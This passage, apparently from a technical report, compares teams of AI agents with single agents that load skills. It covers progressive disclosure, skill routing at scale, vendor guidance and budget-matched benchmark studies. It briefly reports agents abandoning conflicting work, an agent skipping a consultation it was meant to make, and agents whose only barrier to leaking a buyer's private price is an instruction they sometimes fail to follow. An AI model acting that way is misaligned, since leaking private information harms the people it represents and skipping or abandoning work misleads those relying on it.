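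Teams of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of their work, but mainly because the typical agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its changes and worked extensively on files other agents had written.

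The agents that avoided shared files reduced conflicts, but this is a poor strategy when many parts of the work depend on each other. An agent that never opens the valuation program won't cause a conflict in it, but also can't correct its patient numbers. A high merge rate doesn't prove quality either, since every team produced a bad game that was hard to understand and didn't run at human speed.

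Anthropic also tried assigning roles in advance and having one agent act as chief executive and give the others their tasks. Neither made much difference. This is consistent with the success of the safety lead, which had to test the combined result and could repair it, whereas the chief executive's job was to hand out work.

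## One agent that loads skills when it needs them

If one agent writes the whole memo, it doesn't have to tell another agent about the mutation or the currency. It can still get specialist instructions from a library of skills. It loads the licensing skill when it reaches the licences, and the trial results are still in its context.

### From description to instructions

In current agent software, a skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a short description and the full instructions. The folder may also contain templates, reference documents and scripts. An agent uses it in four steps:

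1. At the start of a session, the software puts every skill's name and description into the context. This takes about 100 tokens per skill, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.
2. The agent compares the descriptions with the work it has to do. When one matches, it opens the file, and the full instructions enter the context.
3. It follows the instructions, opens reference documents only if it needs them, and runs scripts without reading their code.
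4. It moves on to the next part with its history intact, and loads another skill if that part needs one.

Developers call this progressive disclosure. Willison (2025) reproduces the instructions given to OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Under these instructions, Codex should use a skill's description to decide whether the skill applies, then read only enough of the file to follow the workflow.

The older alternative is to put every instruction in one prompt. Suppose the buyer has 40 skills with 3,000 tokens of instructions each, and the memo needs four of them. A single prompt would include 120,000 tokens of instructions at every step. With skills, the agent starts with 4,000 tokens of descriptions and has about 16,000 tokens in its prompt once it has loaded all four. It also never loads the rules for valuing a hotel chain, which might contradict those for valuing a drug.

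| | Everything in one prompt | One agent with skills | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | All of them | Short descriptions | Those for one role |
| Knowledge of earlier work | Full history | Full history | Whatever the handover contains |
| Typical failure | Instructions distract or conflict | The agent never loads a skill it needs | A detail disappears in the handover |
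| Parallel work | No | No | Yes |

Some instructions still belong in the prompt. Anthropic released a blueprint for shopping agents in September 2026, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic开源电商Agent首曝实测数据*, reports its rule: instructions that more than a third of traffic needs go into the prompt, and rarer ones become skills. A threshold makes sense because loading a skill takes an additional model call. Let $L$ be the cost of carrying the full instructions through a conversation, $d$ the cost of carrying only the description, and $r$ the cost of the additional call. If a fraction $f$ of conversations needs the instructions, the prompt costs $L$ every time and the skill costs $d + f(L+r)$ on average. The two are equal when

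$$f = \frac{L-d}{L+r}$$

With $L$ at 1,000 tokens, $d$ at 100 and $r$ at 1,700, the threshold is one third. If the instructions are 5,000 tokens long, it rises to 73 per cent, so putting long instructions in a skill can save tokens even when most conversations need them. This calculation counts only tokens and leaves out the risk that the agent never loads the skill, which Liu, Chen and Zhang found to be large in crowded libraries. The blueprint suggests a partial remedy, which is to have ordinary code load the skill when the page a customer came from already shows what they want, rather than leaving the choice to the model.

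*Progressive Disclosure, Measured* compares progressive disclosure with a conventional search system on book-length documents, using three model families and three harnesses. The gain from progressive disclosure depended on the harness. Finding a passage in a book is a different job from following a procedure, but the result is a reason to test skills in the harness that will run them.

### Turning a team into a set of skills

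In a January 2026 experiment, Li converted small agent teams into single agents. A single agent can reproduce a team exactly only if the team's steps can run in sequence, its agents share one history, and they all run on the same underlying model.

The conversion has three stages. The first splits each agent's role into separate abilities, so a licensing lawyer agent that reads contracts and reports royalties might become two skills. The second gives a tool to any ability that needs something outside the model, such as a patent database, and turns the others into written instructions. The third replaces each connection between agents with an instruction about what a skill must output. The royalty skill, for example, would have to produce the whole schedule in the format the pricing skill needs.

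Li classifies pipelines, routers with workers, and writer-critic loops as convertible. The loop is slightly odd, because the formal version of the first condition requires an order without cycles. Presumably the loop qualifies because its rounds can follow one another in a single history. Debates between opponents, independent parallel attempts, and agents with private information aren't convertible.

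The experiment used one convertible team for each of three benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini filled every role in the teams and also ran the single agent.

| Benchmark | Roles in the team | Accuracy, team → one agent | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Decomposer, solver, verifier | 94% → 92% | 1,407 → 616 | 10.6 → 7.5 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | Coder, critic, refiner | 100% → 100% | 1,400 → 749 | 7.2 → 3.0 |
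| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | Router, retriever, reasoner, aggregator | 84% → 88% | 4,359 → 1,816 | 11.7 → 4.6 |

On average, the single agent used 54 per cent fewer tokens than the teams and took half as long. The teams needed three or four model calls per question, and each call repeated the task and the earlier results. The single agent made one call and wrote a labelled section for each skill. Li attributes its higher score on HotpotQA to having all the facts in one context, which is plausible, but four points is a small difference. All six scores are even numbers, which is consistent with 50 questions per benchmark. If that was the number, the single agent answered two more questions correctly than the team on HotpotQA and one fewer on GSM8K.

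The 100 per cent scores on HumanEval are uninformative because Li counted any program with valid syntax as correct, which doesn't show whether the critic found any bugs. The tasks are also easy and short enough to complete in a single answer, unlike a memo that takes dozens of steps. Li observed that conversion helped less when long outputs approached the context limit.

The agent also didn't load skills on demand. Its prompt contained all three or four from the start, in a fixed order, so it never had to choose among them. The experiment is good evidence that role-playing copies of a small model can waste tokens, but weak evidence about agents that pick skills from a library. Li's separate experiments on library size, described earlier, did test how well agents pick skills, and their choices became unreliable as similar skills accumulated.

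The comparison also lacks a plain agent with no roles or skills. If GPT-4o-mini could score 92 per cent at school maths without either, the experiment showed only that one unnecessary structure costs less than another. OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, recommends in *How to Evaluate Agent Skills (And Why You Should)* running each test with and without the skill, because the model might pass without it and the skill might slow it down. The guide treats passing the test as the main measure, and running time and tool use as secondary ones.

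### Finding one skill among 80,000

A buyer with 40 skills can list them all in the prompt, but public collections are far too large for this. For *SkillRouter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled a pool of about 80,000 skills. At 100 tokens each, the descriptions alone would take roughly eight million tokens. A search system therefore has to choose a few candidates to show the agent.

The researchers used 75 tasks for which experts had identified the necessary skills. Their router retrieves 20 candidate skills by comparing embeddings. A second model then reads each candidate alongside the task and ranks the candidates. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which a necessary skill ranked first, depending on what the router could read. The two Qwen3 pairs had no special training for skill routing.

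| Router | Name and description | Improved description | Name, description and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRouter (1.2 billion parameters) | 27.3 | 52.7 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3 pair of the same size | 26.7 | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3 pair with 16 billion parameters | 24.0 | 61.3 | 68.0 |

The two untrained routers scored 37 and 44 points lower when the instructions were hidden. SkillRouter's score also fell, partly because it had been trained with the instructions. To remove this mismatch, Zheng and colleagues trained two versions of the first-stage model on the same examples, one with the instructions and one without. The version with instructions scored 65.3 per cent and the other 51.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points.

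For the middle column, a language model rewrote each correct skill's description after reading the skill's instructions but not the task. The large improvement suggests that many skill authors leave out what distinguishes their skill. But the model rewrote only the correct skills' descriptions, and improving all 80,000 descriptions might help less.

These results expose a weakness in progressive disclosure. An agent normally chooses skills by their descriptions, which don't contain enough information to choose well when many skills are near-duplicates. The search system can read every skill's instructions in advance and show the agent only a short list, which keeps the agent's context small.

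SkillRouter's ten highest-ranked skills included an average of 70.4 per cent of those a task needed, so an agent that relied on this list would lack nearly a third of the skills an expert would supply. The 74 per cent score for first place is also a lenient measure, because 51 of the tasks need several skills and ranking any one of them first counts as correct.

The effect on finished work may be smaller than the gap in retrieval, because agents can often manage without a skill and some of the wrong choices are nearly right. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the correct skill transcribes a recording on the user's own computer, while a competing one sends it to a cloud service. The difference would matter for a confidential board meeting but not for a public lecture. Four coding agents completed more tasks with the skills SkillRouter retrieved than with those from the strongest untrained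 router, and the more capable agents benefited more. With only 75 tasks, SkillRouter's six-point lead over the larger Qwen3 pair in the table amounts to four or five tasks, so it could be due to chance. The effect of hiding the instructions is much too large to explain that way.

### The developers' case for one agent

Developers were arguing for a single agent before skills became common. Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* made the case for OpenHands when GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were current models. One system it criticised was CodeR, a team of five agents that repairs software. A manager writes the plan, and the others reproduce the fault, locate it, edit the code and verify the repair. The verifier can't locate the fault again to confirm the repair, because it doesn't have the locator's tools. Neubig adds that summaries between agents lose useful context and that several prompts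 take more work to maintain.

Replacing a team of specialised agents with a single agent takes one model, one set of tools and one way of giving instructions. Neubig thought the first two were fairly easy, because general models were already good and an agent that can write and run code and browse the web can do most of what a specialist's tools do. Instructions were harder. OpenHands joined all its prompts together, which made them expensive and potentially distracting. The alternative was to retrieve each prompt when the agent needed it, but Neubig knew of little research on doing this for agents.

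Skills are a form of that alternative, and OpenHands has since adopted them. According to its documentation, its software now lists the skills' names and descriptions first and loads the rest of a skill when a task matches. OpenHands (2026) also describes turning its code review routine into a skill, then logging and scoring each use to find improvements. Neubig's argument is based on experience with one product and includes no controlled comparison, but its account of rigid roles doesn't depend on how old the models are.

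Anthropic's *Building agents* (22 October 2026) similarly recommends that companies consider folding routers, planners and subject specialists into the main agent. In Anthropic's comparisons across several companies, one agent with skills frequently produced better work than a team of subagents or a single all-purpose prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay. One customer found that a single agent ran about twice as fast as its team of agents. Another had a dozen specialists behind one customer-facing agent, which made replies slow and inconsistent in tone.

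Anthropic attributes many of these agent teams to how companies are organised. Each department builds an agent for its own work, and a central group adds an orchestrator. The company can end up with hundreds of overlapping subagents, each with tests for its own subtask, and nobody maintaining a test of the whole system.

The article gives three reasons for preferring one agent. An agent that has seen every earlier result can connect them more easily than one working from summaries. Skills remove a main reason for dividing the work, because one agent no longer has to load every instruction at once. Finally, Anthropic argues that models have become much more capable since Opus 4.5. The company has cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80 per cent for its newer models, partly by moving material into skills and tools that load on demand.

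Shopping illustrates the first reason. A request to exchange a jacket may involve the order history, the current basket and the catalogue, so separate agents for returns and search would have to fetch the same data twice or keep passing it back and forth. The drug-company memo is similar at the pricing stage, which needs the trial, the patents and the royalties together, but less so while an agent is reading individual licences.

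This evidence comes from a vendor, Anthropic, which doesn't name the customers or give quality scores. It describes a pattern among deployments that benefited, so a reader can't tell how often folding made things worse. The twofold speed-up is one customer's result and doesn't measure quality. Retailers using Anthropic's shopping agents also reported baskets up to 35 per cent larger, but that doesn't show whether several agents would have sold less. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, points out that the article also advertises Anthropic's migration tools, whose benefits have no independent support.

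Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour teams, though, because it charges by the token and a single agent usually needs fewer tokens than a team. The company had also spent much of the year promoting teams, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 notes in *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026). Some independent engineers have come to similar views. In *Building an internal agent*, lethain describes often thinking that subagents were necessary and then finding a more natural alternative. lethain eventually used subagents for workflows in which ordinary code calls language models.

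Folding specialised agents into one can also break things that worked. Cornelißen recounts one of Anthropic's examples, a support agent that became faster after the merger but began answering a question about delivery dates itself instead of consulting the shipping specialist. Unlike a fixed workflow, which can force a consultation, an agent can skip a skill if it judges that it can answer without it. For the memo, the software should therefore load the licence skill before the licence check begins, rather than leave this to the agent.

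The recommended migration is gradual. A company first collects about ten sample tasks with known good results. It starts with specialists that wait for each other or use the same data, calls them as tools from the main agent, then converts them into skills one at a time. After each change, it checks which tasks now fail. It runs each task more than once, because one of Anthropic's examples showed a regression in only one of two runs. Ten tasks are enough to catch a serious fault but can miss a moderate one, since an agent that fails 10 per cent of the time would pass all ten about 35 per cent of the time.

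### What skills cannot replace

A skill gives an agent new instructions, but the agent remains one process with one context, one underlying model and one set of permissions.

The agent therefore can't work on several parts at once, however many skills it has. It also can't give an independent second opinion in the same context. If it has already put the chance of approval at 45 per cent, that figure is in its history when it estimates again. For this reason, Li excludes independent parallel attempts from conversion.

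A separate context also keeps bulky material out of the main one. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a subagent is useful for questions that require reading dozens of files, because it returns only its findings, and for reviews that should be free of the writer's assumptions. Willison (2026) thinks subagents are valuable mainly because they save the main agent's context. He warns against creating dozens of specialists, since the main agent can review its own work if it has tokens to spare.

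One agent can get some of this benefit by starting afresh. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) found that, in long coding runs, a single agent made faster early progress when it periodically began a new session with an empty conversation than when it resumed the old one. A new coding session can find the earlier work in the files, but an agent that has been reading trial data would have to leave itself notes, and would lose information as in any other handover.

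Private information needs stronger protection than a skill can provide. Suppose one agent knows the most a buyer will pay and also writes to the seller. Only its instructions stop it from revealing the price, and Wang, Goyal and colleagues found that such instructions sometimes fail. An agent that never sees the price can't reveal it. Neubig argues for single agents but makes exceptions for privileged information and for agents that act on behalf of different people.

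Permissions raise a similar problem. According to the OpenHands documentation, an agent can use only the files, tools, secrets and network access available in its environment, whatever skills it loads. If one agent does every part of a task, its environment has to include all the access that any part needs. With subagents, a developer can let a researcher subagent read files but not change them.

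A skill also does not change a model's weights. If a buyer wants a model trained on thousands of licences, or a cheap one for routine extraction, the main agent has to call that model as a tool or subagent, which requires a handover to it and another back. The shopping blueprint makes a comparable exception for a company that already has a mature specialist system with strict compliance requirements. It suggests transferring the whole conversation to that system instead of switching back and forth.

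Cornelißen reports that when subagents are still needed, Anthropic advises dividing work by the context it needs, not by subject. For the memo, that would mean one agent with skills for reading the trial, pricing the drug and writing the recommendation. A second agent, with access to the seller's documents, would check the licences. A third, starting without the main agent's history, would check the finished memo against the sources.

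## Agent teams and single agents compared at equal cost

Adding a legal agent and a checker to the memo also adds model calls, which can improve the result even if the new agents have no specialised ability. If one agent finds the university's right to end the licence in 60 per cent of its attempts, three independent attempts will find it at least once 93.6 per cent of the time, since $1-0.4^3=0.936$. Three copies of the agent with the titles of patent lawyer, contract lawyer and deal lawyer would do equally well. A researcher who compared them with one attempt by one agent would wrongly attribute the 34-point gain to the titles.

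A fair test therefore needs a single-agent baseline, which is the score one agent reaches alone on the same task with the same tools, and a matched budget, which allows both systems the same amount of computation. Researchers have matched budgets by tokens, model calls or steps. Most researchers set equal limits without forcing equal use, so a team can still use more computation than the single agent.

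Another approach is to measure what the extra spending buys. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) defines a team's efficiency as

$$\eta = \frac{R_{\text{team}} - R_{\text{solo}}}{C_{\text{team}} - C_{\text{solo}}}$$

where $R$ is the average reward and $C$ the cost. If a lone agent writes a memo worth 60 points for \$10 and a team writes one worth 72 points for \$40, the team gains 40 points per \$100. That sounds good until somebody gives the lone agent \$40 too. If its memo then earns 75 points, the same money has bought 50 points per \$100 without a team.

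### Anthropic's research system

The strongest early case for teams is Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025), which describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts several subagents at once and combines their findings. On an internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, equivalent to a rise from 40 to 76 per cent, for example. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Willison, who had been sceptical of such teams, wrote in *Anthropic* (2025) that the article had won him over.

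The team also used more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a team typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat and a single agent about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 per cent.

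The 80 per cent figure describes a correlation among results on a different test, so it does not show that tokens produced four fifths of the 90.2 per cent gain. To separate the effect of the extra tokens from that of using a team, Anthropic would have had to give the single agent as many tokens as the team. That was hard at the time because an agent's context held only 200,000 tokens, and separate contexts were one way to use more tokens productively. Running three to five subagents at once, each making several tool calls in parallel, also cut research time by up to 90 per cent on complex questions.

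Newer results on BrowseComp show a smaller gain from using a team. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 83.7 per cent for the best single-agent setup and 86.6 per cent for the multi-agent one, a lead of 2.9 points that would be small even if the team had used no extra tokens. A larger budget can raise a single agent's score by much more. In tests by OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to many models, Claude Opus 5 with a search tool answered 35.8 per cent of questions correctly with one search turn, 66.5 per cent with five and 89.0 per cent with 25.

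### Five layouts on six benchmarks

To remove this confusion, Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with the four team layouts described earlier (independent workers, an orchestrator, peer discussion and the hybrid), using the same prompts and tools throughout. They tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows average success rates in per cent, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

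| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Best layout | Worst layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 34.9 | Orchestrator (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8 | Peer discussion (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9 | Peer discussion (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4 | Independent (+1.7%) | Orchestrator (−19.2%) |
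| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2 | Hybrid (−2.1%) | Independent (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | Hybrid (−39.1%) | Independent (−70.0%) |

Averaged over all benchmarks and layouts, the teams performed 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. Most of the gains came from the Finance Agent benchmark, and without it the teams would have performed about 15 per cent worse on average.

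Two pairs of execution traces show why the extremes are so far apart.

| | Crafting a diorite wall (PlanCraft) | Researching a merger (Finance Agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Looks up the recipe, puts six blocks of diorite in the grid, crafts the wall | Searches the news, then company filings, then follows leads one at a time without covering enough ground |
| Team with an orchestrator | One agent researches the recipe, another checks the inventory, a third crafts the wall | One agent takes regulation and news, another the filings, a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combines them |

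Two of the three crafting agents had nothing useful to do, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. In the merger task, all three agents had useful work they could do independently. In the memo, reading the trial and checking the licences resemble the merger research, while setting the price is closer to crafting the wall.

The budgets were less equal than Kim and colleagues describe. They say all systems were matched for total reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial, but their appendix allows a single agent 10 iterations and three workers under an orchestrator up to 45. In practice, single agents took 7.2 turns on average, independent teams 11.4, peer discussions 26.1, orchestrated teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. The paper reports this increase in turns as an "overhead" of 58 to 515 per cent. Orchestrated teams had nearly the same success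 rate as single agents but about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens.

Extra computation may therefore explain part of the gain on Finance Agent. The losses are more convincing, because those teams did worse despite taking more turns.

### The 45 per cent rule

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 results to predict when a team helps. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the predicted benefit of adding agents is proportional to

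$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The benefit falls to zero at $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45 per cent. Above that level, they expect coordination to cost more than it contributes.

The rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94 per cent) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The published scores reproduce this result if one compares each single agent with the best of its four teams. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where the single agent scored 65 per cent and the best team 70 per cent. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so one task is worth five points, and the best of four teams will often beat the single agent by luck. Three of the nine gains below the threshold amount to a single extra task.

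The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than it first appears. Results from the same benchmark are not independent, and when the researchers allowed for this, the p-value of the term that creates the threshold rose from 0.004 to 0.105. Two of the six main terms stayed significant. One is the single agent's score, which has a positive effect. This means that teams also tend to do well on tasks that a single agent does well, but it does not show that teams stop helping on those tasks. The other term combines that score with a measure of how much coordination failures compound. Its effect is negative, which suggests that such failures do more harm where a single agent already does well and gives the threshold some indirect support.

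The benchmark averages also don't follow the rule closely. Peer discussion improved results on WorkBench, where the single agent scored well above 45 per cent, and an orchestrator worsened them on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored well below that. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems about right. A developer can cheaply run one agent on a sample of tasks first, and a high score is a good reason to ask what a team could still add.

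A second pattern, that coordination suffers more on tasks with many tools, is even less certain. Its p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.205 after the same correction. The sign of the term is also puzzling. When there are many tools, the term lowers the predicted performance of efficient systems, which puts single agents at a disadvantage because they were the most efficient. The best team also showed a gain on WorkBench, which has the most tools (16).

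### Errors, predictions and mixed teams

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for peer discussion, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the execution traces, how much additional work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers the teams give. Independent teams failed 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents 53.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.18. An orchestrator seems to catch some mistakes. Agents ignored facts established earlier at a rate of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent at baseline and 8.3 per cent with an orchestrator.

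The regression predicts success rates only moderately well. It explains about 37 per cent of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to (cross-validated $R^2$ = 0.373). A simpler version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full regression is better for choosing a layout. It correctly predicts the best one for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 54 per cent using the model's ability alone.

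The regression did not repeat even that success with three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid layout would be best for all three, but it never was. Moving from a single agent to the best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45 to 48 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36 to 50 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34 to 48. All three models were stronger than any in the main study, yet the two Gemini models still gained a lot from teamwork.

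The appendix also covers 13 teams that mixed models, again on BrowseComp-Plus. With an orchestrator, mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams using only the stronger model. In peer discussions, they scored 2 points higher. Mixed teams did better when the stronger model was used for the workers rather than the orchestrator. For example, GPT-5-nano directing GPT-5 workers scored 21 per cent, while GPT-5 directing GPT-5-nano workers scored 19. Claude Sonnet 3.7 directing Sonnet 4.5 workers scored 42 per cent. The paper describes this result as a large improvement on an all-Sonnet 4.5 team in one place and as one point worse in another, because it uses two different baselines.

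All of these are general models of different strengths. No team had a member with further training in finance or with documents that the others couldn't open. The study therefore isolates the effect of coordination fairly well but hardly tests specialisation. The models in its main experiment, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind the current ones.

### Six published teams against one agent

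In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran six published team designs in a common framework, BenchAgent. All the designs used GPT-4.1, with the same tools and scoring, on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks. They repeated everything three times.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Tokens relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7 | 1.00 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7 | 1.27 |
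| ChatEval | 74.9 | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7 | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3 | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6 | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9 | 0.49 |

This comparison reports token use but doesn't equalise it. Each run of the basic agent is limited to 15 steps, plus 10 for a search helper, but a team decides how many runs to make. The table is still informative about the designs that used more tokens than the single agent. ChatEval used more than four times as many and got fewer answers right. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used at most half as many tokens as the single agent, so their lower scores don't show how they would do with an equal number.

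EvoAgent beat the single agent in all three runs. The original abstract of *Do More Agents Help?* placed EvoAgent's result within the uncertainty of a single run, so the two further runs strengthened the evidence for its lead. About two thirds of that lead came from BBH, a collection of hard reasoning puzzles, where EvoAgent scored 94.6 per cent and the single agent 78.3. If every benchmark counted equally, the lead would shrink from 3.1 points to 1.2. EvoAgent works by repeatedly changing its agents' prompts, so the search for better prompts may have helped more than having several agents.

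Averages hide large differences between tasks. ChatEval scored 85.3 per cent at following detailed instructions, compared with 63.1 for the single agent, but only 4.4 per cent on competition maths, compared with 48.9. Fu and colleagues examined 371 school maths questions from one ChatEval run. Between the first expert's answer and the team's final one, 36 correct answers became wrong and 6 wrong ones became correct.

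On GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks with web searches and files, the team Jarvis solved 46.7 per cent and the single agent 37.6 per cent, and Jarvis used 28 per cent fewer tokens. This is one of the better results for a team, but with another model, Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six teams. The researchers also tested a Claude Code workflow, running on GPT-4.1, that created agents as it needed them. It solved 66.7 per cent of the tasks with about an eighth of the single agent's tokens. The comparison isn't controlled, because the workflow had different step limits and software, but it suggests that good software can matter more than the number of agents.

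### Equal budgets for thinking

A theoretical argument suggests that one agent should never lose if it has all the information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that a team's agents write from $C$. Since the messages depend on $Y$ only through $C$,

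$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Summarising a trial report can't add information about whether the drug works.

The lowest error rate achievable from the full report also can't be higher than the lowest achievable from the summary. Suppose a pricing agent uses a certain method to get a price from the summary. An agent with the full report could write the same summary and apply the same method, which would produce exactly the same errors, or it might find a better method.

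However, a real agent may fail to use information it holds. Tran and Kiela account for this in their theory by replacing $C$ with a degraded version $\tilde C$, which represents what the agent effectively takes in. The theorem doesn't establish whether $\tilde C$ or $M$ contains more information about the answer, so a team with good summaries can outperform a single agent. Unlike their experiment, the theorem has no thinking budget and compares the best possible methods, however much computation they take. With little time, an agent with the full report may do worse than one with a good summary.

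The argument also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside $C$. If the legal agent can open documents that the single agent can't, the inequality doesn't apply.

To test the idea, Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They used questions that required combining several facts and tested four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the sequential team, each worker solves one step and passes on the result. The subtask team works on the parts in parallel, and the role team includes two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate, two agents criticise each other's answers, and in the ensemble, a judge picks one of several independent answers. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

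| Thinking tokens | Single | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the highest average score at every budget from 500 tokens up. Its lead was clearest at 1,000 tokens and shrank to less than a point over three of the teams at 10,000. Tran and Kiela set aside the results at 100 tokens because the models barely reason at that limit. Even at larger budgets, a team sometimes scored higher than the single agent. For example, on the harder set of questions with 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0 per cent in a debate and 41.9 per cent alone.

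Equal limits again did not lead to equal use. Under the same 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced roughly twice as much visible thinking in the sequential team as it did alone, but the team was less accurate. Of 1,175 questions, only the single agent was right on 124, and only the team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to a correct answer the single agent had missed but more often led it to a wrong one.

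Tran and Kiela then damaged the context, using Qwen3-30B and 1,000 thinking tokens. When they masked 70 per cent of the tokens, or replaced 70 per cent with random ones, the sequential team overtook the single agent. The single agent stayed ahead when they masked or replaced only 30 per cent, and when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. Adding irrelevant sentences is the closest of these conditions to an ordinary cluttered context. But the experiment used short questions without tools, and an agent deep into a long task may have more trouble with its context than a few distracting sentences cause.

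### Other tests in 2026

*PACE* (November 2026) pools comparisons from several studies. With the same number of thinking tokens, teams scored 0.7 points lower than single agents on average and won a third of 96 comparisons. With the same number of iterations, they scored 4.2 points lower over 18 comparisons. The 96 comparisons come from Tran and Kiela's data, and the 18 appear to come from Kim and colleagues' results with 20 tasks each, so these figures don't independently confirm those studies.

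*PACE* also shows how much the results depend on the baseline. In one set of 107 comparisons, teams were ahead of a single agent that answered once 42 per cent of the time, but ahead of a stronger baseline only 25 per cent. The stronger baseline was the highest of several scores, which biases the comparison against teams. In another study, two team designs beat repeated sampling with a vote by 1.3 and 2.7 points at roughly equal computation.

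*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) is a cleaner test of roles. It keeps a model's weights fixed and searches for better prompts for either one agent or a team with three roles, using the same total number of model calls. The search raised the single agent's success rate by 9.7 points and the team's by 11.2, but the 1.5-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.80). Even with two to three times as much computation, the team only tied with the single agent at 73.9 per cent.

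A single agent is not always cheaper than a team. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), the single agent used roughly four times as many input tokens as the team because its prompt contained every role's instructions at every step. With GPT-4.1, accuracy was about equal, at 65.5 per cent for the single agent and 66.1 per cent for the team. With the reasoning model o4-mini, the single agent scored 93.2 per cent and the team 90.4 per cent. The team is clearly better value with GPT-4.1, but a fairer comparison would use a single agent that loads each role's instructions only when it needs them.

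Teams don't reliably produce more varied ideas either. Encheng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, gave single agents and teams the same prompts for creative tasks. Parallel agents often had overlapping ideas, while a single agent could see what it had already written and avoid repeating it. The most varied results came from asking one agent for several answers at once. For the memo, asking one agent for ten possible rival drugs in a single request may therefore work better than asking ten agents for one each. In coding, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

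### What equal budgets mean for specialists

None of these experiments both holds the budget equal and gives agents different skills through training or private information. Two theoretical papers help show what such a test would have to control for.

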